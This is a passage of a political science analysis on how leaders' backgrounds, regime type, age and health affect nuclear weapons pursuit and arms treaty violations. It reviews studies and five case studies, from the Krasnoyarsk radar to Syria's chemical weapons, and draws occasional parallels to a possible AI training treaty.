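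Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that, other things being equal, a former rebel was 6.4 times as likely as another leader to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year. In the unadjusted data for the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing them in 8.4 per cent of observations and other leaders in 2.2 per cent. *Rebel With A Bomb*, their 2015 summary of the published study, describes former rebels as "five times more likely" to pursue nuclear weapons.

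Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that former rebels are more likely to pursue the bomb partly because they distrust allies. Someone who has fought a government knows how easily governments fall, and may not want his country's survival to depend on a foreign promise. De Gaulle feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, but he still withdrew France from NATO's military command and insisted on a French bomb. Japan's leaders since the 1950s, none of them former rebels, have generally relied on American protection. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also find that alliances with nuclear powers seem to deter other leaders from pursuing the bomb, but not former rebels. Their other explanation is that successful rebels have taken a great risk and won, so they may underestimate later risks. They could not establish which reason matters more.

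Leaders who pursued nuclear weapons tended to start early in their time in office. Muammar Gaddafi and Brazil's Ernesto Geisel began the year after taking power. A leader with a long horizon would want to start early to have the best chance of still being in office when the weapon is ready. But a leader who already wants the bomb when he takes office has no reason to wait, whatever his horizon.

It can also be hard to tell who decided to pursue a weapon. Yugoslavia changed its head of state every year in the 1980s, so the data show six leaders pursuing a bomb between 1982 and 1987. None could expect to still be in office when it was finished. Either they cared about what happened after they left, or someone else was making the decision. For Iran, the 2013 paper lists two presidents, Rafsanjani and Khatami, while the 2015 summary names Ali Khamenei. The main result holds without France and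 Yugoslavia, which both had many leaders in quick succession.

### Education abroad and the capacity to build a bomb

Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, examined where leaders went to university. Leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. Leaders who had studied anywhere in the West were, on average, less likely to pursue either kind.

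Matsuura and colleagues suggest that people who study in a nuclear power see the status and security that the bomb brings, but also absorb a strong Western taboo against chemical and biological weapons. A general trait such as ambition would not explain this contrast as well, because it would probably push a leader towards both kinds of weapon. But the data include leaders who continued a programme as well as those who began one. For example, Indira Gandhi, who studied at Oxford, inherited India's nuclear programme from Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had studied in India.

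Most of the chemical weapons programmes in these data, which end in 2000, did not violate a ban on possession. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons, but the convention against possessing chemical weapons took effect only in 1997. The equivalent convention for biological weapons took effect in 1975.

Governments can also acquire much of what they need for a bomb without breaking a treaty. Nuclear latency is the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly. *When personalism matters* (2024) counts a state as having latency if it can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, even on a laboratory scale. An otherwise average personalist regime had about a 10 per cent chance of having latency in a given year, compared with 5 per cent for other regimes. Among states with latency, the more personalist ones also started more armed disputes, but the evidence that latency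 caused this is weak except at high levels of personalism.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permits enrichment and reprocessing under inspection. A cap on AI training would probably leave its members with a similar lawful capacity, because the same chips can carry out both permitted and forbidden training runs.

### How many of these programmes broke a treaty

These studies measure the pursuit of nuclear weapons, whether or not the country had promised to forgo them. The NPT, which took effect in March 1970, forbids every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons. A programme therefore violated it only if work continued after the treaty had taken effect and the country had joined.

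This rules out most of the well-known cases. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel had all acquired nuclear weapons before 1970. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after giving up their programmes. Sweden ended its programme before the treaty took effect, and Egypt ratified seven years after its programme ended, by Singh and Way's dating. Australia ratified in January 1973, the last year they list for its programme, so the overlap probably appears only because they date programmes by year.

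Eight countries remain. Singh and Way classify Romania and Yugoslavia as only exploring nuclear weapons.

| Country | Pursuit, Singh and Way | Pursuit, Jo and Gartzke | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | from 1985 | from 1974 | from 1970 |
| Iraq | 1982–1995 | 1973–2002 | from 1970 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | none | from 1975 |
| North Korea | 1980–2005 | 1982–2005 | 1985 to 2003 (exit disputed) |
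| South Korea | 1970–1978 | 1972–1975 | from 1975 |
| Taiwan | 1967–1977 | 1976 | from 1970 |
| Romania | none | 1981–1989 | from 1970 |
| Yugoslavia | none | 1953–1963, 1982–1987 | from 1970 |

By Singh and Way's dates, only Iraq and Iran started a programme after joining. The other four were already pursuing a weapon when they joined and carried on. Two of the 17 programme starts were violations, one by a personalist regime and the other by an autocracy that Way and Weeks do not class as personalist. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, four of the 15 starts were violations (Iran, Iraq, Taiwan and Romania). Yugoslavia's second programme is not counted because the method follows each country only until its first. These numbers are far too small to show whether regime type affects the decision to begin a violation.

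Governments under the treaty account for about 100 of the roughly 250 years of pursuit in Singh and Way's list up to 2009. Counting years overstates the evidence, because Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea account for more than 80 of the years under the treaty. Libya's programme ran for 29 years under the treaty, so it counts 29 times, although it may reflect a single decision by one man.

Pursuit as these researchers define it also differs from a legal finding that a country broke an agreement. By 2011, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects members' nuclear sites, had found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Neither list of dates includes Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007.

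Fuhrmann and Horowitz do account for treaty membership. In their main model, a member's odds of pursuing a weapon are about 60 per cent lower than a non-member's. Much of this difference could reflect which countries chose to join, as von Stein's work on selection suggests. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of leaders includes six countries that pursued weapons while under the treaty (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Yugoslavia), and a former rebel led each country when its programme began. They do not discuss this pattern. It suggests that former rebels may be more likely to violate the treaty, but former rebels also led many countries that complied with it.

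### Whether personalist rule is the cause

A dangerous neighbour might lead a country both to concentrate power in one leader and to seek nuclear weapons. Personalist regimes would then pursue nuclear weapons more often even if personalism had no effect of its own.

Way and Weeks use a country's number of land borders as their main measure of threat because a ruler cannot easily change it. They leave military disputes out of their main models because personalist rulers start more of them, so controlling for disputes could remove part of the effect of personalism. When they use disputes or long-running rivalries instead of borders, the estimated effect of personalism stays about the same or rises. The result also holds when they compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as geography. These checks make threat a less likely explanation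 for the result, but they would not capture a new threat that has not yet led to a clash, such as a rival's suspected bomb programme.

A ruler's personal history may explain part of the effect of personalist rule. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz include both rebel experience and personalist rule in one model, former rebels have about seven times the odds of pursuing a weapon, and personalist rule roughly triples the odds. The second estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Someone willing to overthrow a government may also be more willing to concentrate power and seek a bomb. If so, limiting a ruler's power might prevent fewer programmes than Way and Weeks's figures suggest.

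### Wanting a bomb and managing to build one

A government that is bad at building bombs will spend more years trying. If two kinds of government are equally likely to start a programme, but one succeeds after six years and the other fails after 30, the second will show five times as many years of pursuit. Counting only programme starts avoids this problem, so Way and Weeks's estimate of about 2.5 is a better guide to intentions than the much larger figures for years of pursuit. Fuhrmann and Horowitz made a similar check by counting each leader only once, and former rebels still had about four times the odds.

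Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, argues that personalist rulers are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them, because they weaken the state to keep power for themselves. Saddam Hussein fragmented Iraq's institutions, and Gaddafi dismantled Libya's. Weak institutions make a programme hard to oversee and burdensome for the ruler to manage in detail himself. Libya's programme failed badly, while Iraq's was dangerously close to a breakthrough when the 1991 ceasefire interrupted it.

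Poor management should make cheating less attractive, because it makes the programme less likely to succeed. But a ruler who cannot oversee his programme may not know how badly it is going, so he may start or continue one that he would reject if he were better informed.

Personalist rulers' poor management of weapons programs might protect an AI treaty less than it has protected the NPT. Libya started with very little nuclear expertise, but a personalist ruler whose country already has companies that train advanced AI could order them to do a forbidden training run, and they might finish before his interference did much damage.

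## Leader age, mortality and legacy

Even a ruler whom nobody can remove will eventually die. An old leader may violate an arms agreement because he doesn't expect to live long enough to face the consequences. He may also comply, because he has little time left to enjoy what he would gain by cheating and has a reputation to protect.

In the model of cheating, both predictions can be right, depending on when the prize and penalties come. Suppose an eighty-year-old ruler has a 6 per cent chance of dying each year and can lose power only by dying. If the prize comes in year 3 and the penalties run from year 5 to year 14, he will cheat for a prize of at least 2.8 units, while a leader certain to stay in power would need 4.1. If the prize comes in year 8 and the penalties start in year 1, he needs 6.5 units instead of 5.4. These shifts are fairly small. His chance of remaining in power for another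 year is 0.94, so his horizon is longer than that of a healthy politician whose chance is 0.90.

A ruler with a constant 6 per cent annual risk of death has about a 40 per cent chance of living to see the end of a fifteen-year nuclear programme, but a 94 per cent chance of living to see the end of a one-year AI project. This difference is relevant to an AI treaty because Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73.

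Younger politicians' longer time horizons do not always make them more responsible. In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano studied how Italian mayors adjust taxes or spending to suit the electoral calendar, a pattern known as the political budget cycle. Among mayors who could run again, the younger ones did this more often, probably because they expected longer careers and so had more to gain from winning.

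### What else changes with age

Older leaders tend to have been in office longer, but Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, found a correlation of only 0.3 between age and time in office. A 75-year-old who took power last month is as close to death as one who has ruled for thirty years, but the longer-serving leader has supporters who expect to keep their privileges. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, argue that the loyalty of such supporters affects whether a leader starts a dispute with another country. The effect of term limits can also be mistaken for an effect of age. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, found that leaders who cannot run again start more conflicts, and these leaders are also older than they were in their first term.

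Old leaders in a given period also belong to the same generation. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014) covers more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had been rebels, or who had served in the military without seeing combat, were the most likely to start disputes and wars. If many leaders in their seventies had served in a peacetime army fifty years earlier, a researcher could mistake the effect of that service for an effect of age.

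### Age and the use of force

The two main studies of age and international conflict disagree. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, older leaders were more likely to start militarised disputes and to escalate them. The effect of age was greatest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, however, the relative risk of conflict fell as the ruler aged.

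The sample is less informative than its size suggests. Today's countries form fewer than 20,000 pairs, so the same pairs must appear many times, and each leader's age is repeated in every pair that includes their country.

Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying close elections between candidates of very different ages. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate barely won than when the younger one did.

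Regression discontinuity compares cases on either side of a cut-off, here a tied election. A candidate who wins by a few hundred votes could easily have lost because of chance events such as the weather. Countries where the older candidate barely won should therefore resemble countries where he barely lost, including in how dangerous their neighbours are. Researchers plot later conflict against the older candidate's margin of victory, with defeats as negative margins, and fit a line on each side of zero. The gap between the lines at zero estimates the effect of electing the older candidate. Researchers can test the comparison by checking whether the two groups of countries had similar populations and incomes before the election.

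This design deals with a serious weakness in the older study by Horowitz and colleagues, whose results could reflect confounding. Voters who expect a war may choose an older leader because they want someone experienced, and Magni Berton and Panel cite experimental evidence that people prefer older-looking leaders in wartime. Older leaders would then face more disputes because of the danger that brought them to power, even if their age caused none of them.

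The difference in regimes probably explains less. The evidence from close elections covers only democracies, while Horowitz and colleagues also included autocracies, but they found that age increased the risk of starting disputes in democracies too. The studies also measured different outcomes, since a country can engage in a conflict that its leader neither started nor escalated.

Bertoli and Hazlett (2025) explain in *Seeing Like a District* that close-election designs estimate the effect of electing an older candidate, which is different from the effect of age. The older candidate may also have more experience, belong to a different party or have fought in a war, and a narrow result does not separate these traits from age. Bertoli and Hazlett found that 17 of 28 recent articles using such designs in three leading journals were inconsistent about which effect they had estimated.

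How candidates reach a close race can make this problem worse. John Marshall, a critic of these designs, argues, for example, that where voters are biased against women, a woman who nearly ties with a man is probably the more competent candidate, because she had to overcome the bias. If voters distrust old candidates, those who nearly tie may likewise be unusually capable, which could explain the peace that follows.

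Marshall thinks this complexity limits the value of the results. Bertoli, who also worked on the age study, and Hazlett reply that people often want to know the combined effect. That is true for a foreign government wondering what to expect if the older candidate wins a close election. The combined effect is less helpful for deciding whether the approach of death changes a leader's calculations, because that requires knowing the effect of age itself.

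"Older" in this study also means older than the opponent, in elections where the candidates' ages differed by at least ten years. A 50-year-old who beats a 38-year-old counts as older, while a 60-year-old who beats a 75-year-old counts as younger. The finding may therefore have little to do with leaders near the end of their lives.

A large effect estimated from close elections also deserves some suspicion. *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a statistician's blog post, rejects a published claim that candidates for American governor who narrowly win live five to ten years longer than those who narrowly lose. The result was statistically significant, but the post rejects it partly on grounds of common sense. An effect of leaders' age on conflict is much more plausible, but close national elections between candidates of very different ages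 are rare, and chance can produce large differences in small samples.

The two studies of age and conflict do not measure treaty violation, nor does the research on how age and illness affect a leader's hold on power. Disputes are also a poor test of time horizons. The gains and losses from a border clash can come within months, when even a very old leader is still likely to be in office. If age matters in such a clash, the reason may be temperament or experience. A leader's expected lifespan should matter more in decisions whose consequences arrive ten years later, such as starting a nuclear programme.

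Way and Weeks found that personalist rulers are the most likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The reversal in personalist regimes may not mean that these rulers become less likely to do so as they age. Reckless rulers are more likely to have fallen earlier, so those who reach old age may always have been cautious. A ruler who avoids open disputes might also prefer a secret weapon to a confrontation.

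### Ageing and ill autocrats

How long an old autocrat can expect to rule depends partly on whether his opponents are willing to wait for him to die. Magni Berton and Panel argue that people who dislike a ruler are less likely to rebel if he will probably die soon. Their example is the papacy, where no one can dismiss a pope. Since 1503, popes have on average been elected at 64 and reigned for about ten years. Electing an old man limits how long a bad pope is likely to reign.

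Magni Berton and Panel tested this on 149 countries between 1946 and 2001. They counted 171 outbreaks of civil conflict over control of the government, each with at least 25 battle deaths. They found the expected pattern in what they call weakly institutionalised autocracies, which have no single ruling party, military government or royal family to organise the succession. There, each extra year of the ruler's age reduced the odds of an outbreak by about 5 per cent. At that rate, the odds under a 79-year-old ruler would be about a third of those under a 59-year-old.

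Age had no clear effect in democracies, military regimes or single-party regimes, where opponents have other ways to replace a leader. In monarchies the risk seemed to rise with age, perhaps because relatives fought over the succession, but the data contain only six such conflicts. A later version of the study, *Alternation through Death* (2018), covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and again finds that a leader's age reduces the likelihood of violent rebellion in dictatorships but not in democracies.

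If opponents do wait, an old autocrat is safer than his age suggests and can plan further ahead, but the benefit is probably limited. Civil conflict broke out in about 3 per cent of the years in weakly institutionalised autocracies, so reducing the risk by two thirds makes the ruler safer by about 2 percentage points a year. His risk of dying rises by more than that over the same twenty years of ageing. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) analysed 1,473 leaders, of whom about 0.8 per cent died in office each year. Its estimates imply that being twenty years older multiplies this risk by about five, which would raise it to about 4 per cent. The lower risk of conflict would then offset at most two thirds of the increase in mortality, and less if rebels usually lose.

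A dying ruler's supporters may desert him before he dies. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, and a dying leader cannot promise them any. An insider who stays with him risks being replaced when a successor chooses new favourites, and so has reason to back a rival early. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters of chronically ill leaders may also do nothing to stop a popular uprising, and give the examples of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986.

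Leaders conceal their illnesses, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith inferred each leader's health from when and how he died. A leader was nearly four times as likely as a healthy one to lose power at home in the year that a chronic disease such as cancer would kill him. Other natural causes of death multiplied the risk by about two and a half. Apart from illness, a leader ten years older was about 60 per cent more likely to lose power by irregular means, such as a coup or revolution.

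This seems to conflict with Magni Berton and Panel's finding that old rulers face fewer rebellions. But a rebel can gain by waiting for the ruler to die, while a general in the government may lose by waiting. An ageing autocrat could therefore face less danger from rebels and more from his own officers, in which case his age would shorten his time horizon overall.

Losing power could hasten a leader's death, which may explain some of the link between illness and removal. This is less likely with cancer than with heart attacks. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also write that illness is especially dangerous for autocrats, but their estimate of the difference between autocrats and democratic leaders is too imprecise to confirm this.

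For a leader with a 10 per cent yearly risk of removal, the increase found for chronic illness would raise the risk to about a third. He would be less likely to stay in office from one year to the next than the least secure leader in the earlier model, even before counting the chance that he dies there. Like that leader, he would be tempted mainly by a quick gain.

Some evidence suggests that ill leaders try to buy loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth was about 2 percentage points higher in the year a chronically ill leader died. They think such leaders reward their supporters more generously, and perhaps liberalise, to stay in power. By contrast, Magni Berton and Panel cite research by Jong-A-Pin and Mierau in which ageing dictators produced less growth because their time horizons shortened. A healthy ruler who neglects the distant future may behave differently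 from a sick one trying to stay in power.

Foreign governments may judge a leader's condition by what they see of him. Byun and Carson (2023), in *More than a Number*, used declassified documents to study American views of three ageing leaders in Cold War Asia: Syngman Rhee of South Korea, and Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai of China. Signs of senility in a face-to-face meeting led to harsh judgments, while seeming unexpectedly fit could improve an old leader's standing. These impressions affected whether Washington dealt with the leader or tried to bypass him. If negotiators make an arms agreement with an old leader's subordinates, it may depend more on people who expect to outlive him, though he could still order a violation.

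### Legacy

A leader who cares how people will remember him gives some weight to events after his death, which affects his decision in the same way as concern for his party or country. Suppose the eighty-year-old in the model gives those events half the weight he would give them if he were still alive. Then the smallest early prize for which he would cheat rises from 2.8 to 3.5 units, and the smallest late prize falls from 6.5 to 5.8.

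Other states can impose sanctions only if they discover a violation in time to respond, but a leader's reputation can also suffer long afterwards, when archives open or scientists publish memoirs. If a secret has a 50 per cent chance of coming out in time for sanctions and a 90 per cent chance of coming out eventually, a leader who worries about how historians will judge him faces a higher risk of disgrace than of sanctions. This deters him only if he expects people to condemn the violation. A leader who expects his country to honour him as the father of its bomb may want the secret to come out.

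The desire for a legacy is hard to separate from ordinary state interest, because leaders usually describe their ambitions as the needs of the country. A historian can look for decisions where the two motives would lead to different choices. A leader concerned only with the country should be willing to let a successor finish the work and take the credit, unless delay would do harm, while one concerned with his legacy may insist on acting before he leaves, even if waiting would not harm the country. Private papers can help, as can the advice of officials who shared the leader's view of the national interest but would get none of the credit.

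Lyndon Johnson, for example, sought arms talks with the Soviet Union in his last months as American president. He had announced in March 1968 that he would not seek re-election. That August he was about to announce a summit in the Soviet Union to open talks on limiting nuclear missiles, but cancelled the announcement when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. He continued to seek a summit after Richard Nixon won the November election, although Nixon opposed one and would take office in January. The talks opened under Nixon in November 1969.

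Johnson's persistence after the election suggests that he wanted the achievement for himself, since Nixon could have held the same summit a few months later. But the United States also had a reason to hurry, because it had begun testing missiles with several warheads that August, and these would be harder to limit once both sides had them. We cannot tell from the timing alone which motive mattered more. In either case, Johnson was trying to start arms control talks before he left office, so a short time horizon and concern for legacy can also lead a president to seek an agreement.

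## Leaders' circumstances when past agreements were broken

Statistical comparisons reveal little about a leader's circumstances when he decided to break an agreement. Five violations are known well enough to examine more closely: the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, North Korea's uranium enrichment, Russia's 9M729 missile, Iran's weapons research before 2004 and the chemical weapons that Syria kept after 2013. The questions for each are who made the decision and when, how long he had held office, how secure he was and how old he was. They also include what he hoped to gain, how soon he expected discovery, how soon it came and who bore the consequences. Of the five governments, only the Soviet one admitted its violation, so the answers for the others come mostly from foreign intelligence services and international inspectors.

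### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Because a large radar could guide such defences across a whole country, the treaty allowed new large radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a radar deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). The site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced inland. Leonid Brezhnev had by then led the Soviet Union for almost fifteen years. He was 72 and in poor health, but his colleagues showed no sign of wanting to remove him. It is unclear how involved he personally was in the plan.

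The radar offered the Soviet Union only a modest benefit. It would close a gap in the Soviet system for detecting a missile attack, but Podvig doubts that the gap mattered much, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were poorly suited to a disarming first strike. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a CIA report of June 1986, which found that the planners had chosen an inland site to be near transport and save money. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave the American secretary of state much the same explanation in 1989, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

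The radar building at Abalakovo was 86 metres high, so nobody could have expected to hide it. Podvig writes that the Soviet government hoped to avoid a dispute by calling it a space-tracking station, which the treaty allowed inland. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) records that American analysts spotted it in July 1983, after two to two and a half years of construction. That was nearly four years after the decision and eight months after Brezhnev's death.

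The dispute therefore fell to his successors. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, conceded in an internal note, later published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev's government kept denying it in public. Shevardnadze offered to dismantle the radar if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for an agreed period, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In October 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM", the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He also said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, a claim Hoffman calls dubious because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about the radar two years earlier.

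### North Korea's uranium enrichment

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Kim Jong Il had taken over three months earlier, when his father died. In the mid- or late 1990s, North Korea began acquiring uranium enrichment equipment, which offered a second route to a bomb. Kim was then in his mid-fifties, and the country was in a famine or just emerging from one. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges. Kim's personal approval is an inference, although it is hard to imagine such a programme without it. It is not known how long he expected the programme to stay secret.

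American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said that North Korean officials had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied having admitted it. In 2007 American intelligence officials lowered their confidence that the country was pursuing enrichment on a production scale, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. This proved that it could enrich uranium by 2010 but did not establish how far the programme had got in 2002. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, so the breach was indirect. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in late 2002. Kim Jong Il then restarted the plutonium programme, tested a bomb in 2006 and ruled until he died in 2011.

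### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed missiles with these ranges to be launched from ships and aircraft, and let both sides test those missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to hide its development of the 9M729 missile, which probably began by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could have been lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Coats, then head of American intelligence, thought Russia probably expected its work on similar, permitted missiles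 at the same site to conceal the violation.

Vladimir Putin was then in his early fifties and about five years into his presidency. He had easily won re-election in 2004, but the constitution required him to step down in 2008. He became prime minister that year and president again in 2012. His approval of the missile is inferred, but his government's dislike of the treaty is better documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that in 2007 Putin threatened to withdraw over American plans for missile defences in Europe, while the senior official Sergei Ivanov said that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia could have left lawfully, but that would have freed the United States to build the same missiles. Coats believed Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained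 while building its own.

Russia began testing the missile in 2008. American officials noticed the tests that year but took until about 2011 to conclude that the missile was ground-launched. They told members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced the violation in 2014. Some senators suspected that Barack Obama's administration had kept quiet to protect another arms treaty, but a State Department official said the early tests had looked like permitted work on a naval or air-launched missile.

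Russia denied any violation. After the United States published the missile's name in 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its longest flight was less than 480 kilometres. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian military source as saying that one 9M729 flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters also examined photographs of fragments marked 9M729 from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. The denial is now hard to believe, although Russia could have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended.

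### Iran's weapons work before 2004

In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to building a nuclear explosive. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 describe a more ambitious plan for a small number of warheads. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb and calls such documents forgeries. The organised programme seems to have taken shape around 2000, when Ali Khamenei was about 60 and had been supreme leader for some ten years. He controlled the armed forces, so outsiders infer that he approved it. They also infer that he expected to gain a bomb or the ability to build one quickly.

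An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site in August 2002, and documents about the weapons work reached American intelligence in 2004. By then Khamenei's government had apparently halted most of the work. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had done so in late 2003 because of international pressure. The United Nations imposed sanctions from December 2006, mainly because Iran would not stop enriching uranium. The sanctions damaged the economy while Khamenei was still in power.

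### Syria's chemical weapons after 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. Bashar al-Assad was 48, had ruled for thirteen years and was fighting a civil war he might well have lost. His government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and precursors, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. By 2014 inspectors were finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the treaty's inspectors held the Syrian government responsible, and concluded that the sarin had most likely contained a precursor from the original stockpile. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. If the finding is right, Syria kept some of its stock or the means to make more, presumably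 to use against rebels. The United States struck Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. Syria lost its vote in the treaty organisation in 2021. Assad held on until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, leaving his successors to find and destroy what was left.

### The five cases compared

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | North Korea | 9M729 | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
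| Leader | Brezhnev (personal role unclear) | Kim Jong Il (inferred) | Putin (inferred) | Khamenei (inferred) | Assad (inferred) |
| Decision | September 1979 | Mid- or late 1990s | Probably mid-2000s | Around 2000 | Around October 2013 |
| Years in office | 15 | 2 to 4 | About 5 | About 10 | 13 |
| Age | 72 | Mid-fifties | Early fifties | About 60 | 48 |
| Security | Secure but ill | New, during or after a famine | Secure, but with a term limit | Secure | In a civil war |
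| Expected prize | Better warning of attack, at lower cost | Second route to a bomb (inferred) | Missiles that could reach Europe or Asia (inferred) | A bomb, or the ability to build one (inferred) | Weapons for the war (inferred) |
| Expected delay before discovery | Short for the building; its purpose would stay in dispute | Unknown | Long enough to deploy it (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Actual delay | Nearly 4 years | About 4 to 6 years | About 6 years | About 2 to 4 years | Under 1 year for doubts, 3½ for strong evidence |
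| In office when the penalty came | Gorbachev | Kim | Putin | Khamenei | Assad, then his successors |

The evidence is weakest in the row for expected delay. The theories depend on when a leader expects to be caught, but there is no evidence of this for three of the five, and Coats's account of Russian expectations is an adversary's guess. In two cases, the violator seems to have relied on an ambiguity in the treaty more than on secrecy. The Soviet Union misdescribed a radar it could not hide, and Russia used an exception for missile tests in a similar way. Governments can do this when a treaty limits something according to its purpose.

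The actual delays were about two to six years. Brezhnev died before other governments found out, but the other four leaders still held power when they did. In that time, a government could also finish several of the one-year data centre projects that Finke describes.

### Secure and insecure leaders

All five leaders were hard for citizens to remove, as McGillivray and Smith would predict, and four had been in office for about five years or longer. But they did not necessarily all feel safe. Assad had already lost much of his territory, and Kim ruled a starving country that his father had dominated for nearly half a century.

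In the models, slow programmes with lasting results suit secure leaders, while insecure leaders do better with quick gains. Iran and Syria fit this fairly well. Khamenei could expect to be in power when a long programme finished. Assad already had the weapons, so he needed no programme, and he needed every advantage he could get that year. If he lost the war he could expect exile or death, so the prospect of later sanctions can hardly have mattered much. This resembles a failing autocrat's gamble, except that keeping the weapons might have seemed the cautious choice to him.

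Russia's 9M729 missile fits less well. Putin was secure in office and the programme was slow, taking about ten years from the start of development to deployment in December 2016. But the advantage was neither large nor lasting. James Mattis, the American defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and the United States could build similar missiles once the treaty ended. Putin may have valued the missiles more than Mattis did, or expected the treaty to collapse anyway.

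Kim and Brezhnev fit the theory badly. Kim was new to power and began a programme that would take many years. He was also heir to a dynasty and expected to rule for life, as he did. But citing this to defend the theory would let it explain either choice after the fact, with famine making a leader insecure when he takes a quick gain and dynasty making him secure when he starts a slow programme. Brezhnev, at 72, approved a radar that would start work no earlier than the mid-1980s. He was unlikely to still be in power when the benefit or the penalty came, so his time horizon gave him little reason to care either way. The decision makes more sense as one by planners who wanted a cheaper site and expected to defend it with a legal argument.

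Regime type explains no more than tenure does. Brezhnev led a ruling party whose senior members had removed his predecessor, and Way and Weeks do not classify Iran as personalist. In both governments, some people could have objected, at least in principle. Age explains even less, since the other four leaders were between their late forties and about 60.

### Who paid

Only the Soviet case fits the worry that leaders will cheat and leave the penalty to a successor. Gorbachev inherited the radar in 1985, and it obstructed the strategic arms treaty he needed. He gave up the building, which Shevardnadze compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, and faced resistance at home. An American negotiator heard that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Shevardnadze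 spoke of complaints, apparently from the military, that Soviet interests were being forgotten.

The United States did not give Gorbachev the fresh start that leader-specific punishment would have allowed. Another State Department Office of the Historian editorial note shows that in November 1988, more than three years after he took power, American officials were still calling the radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty and demanding that he dismantle it. Gorbachev could have blamed Brezhnev for the radar in 1985, but his government defended it for four more years. A new leader who repeats the old denial becomes partly responsible for the violation, but one reason to repeat it is that the other side might make concessions to have the radar removed. A Soviet memo of November 1987, signed by Shevardnadze and other senior figures, suggested pressing Washington for concessions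 in return for action on the radar.

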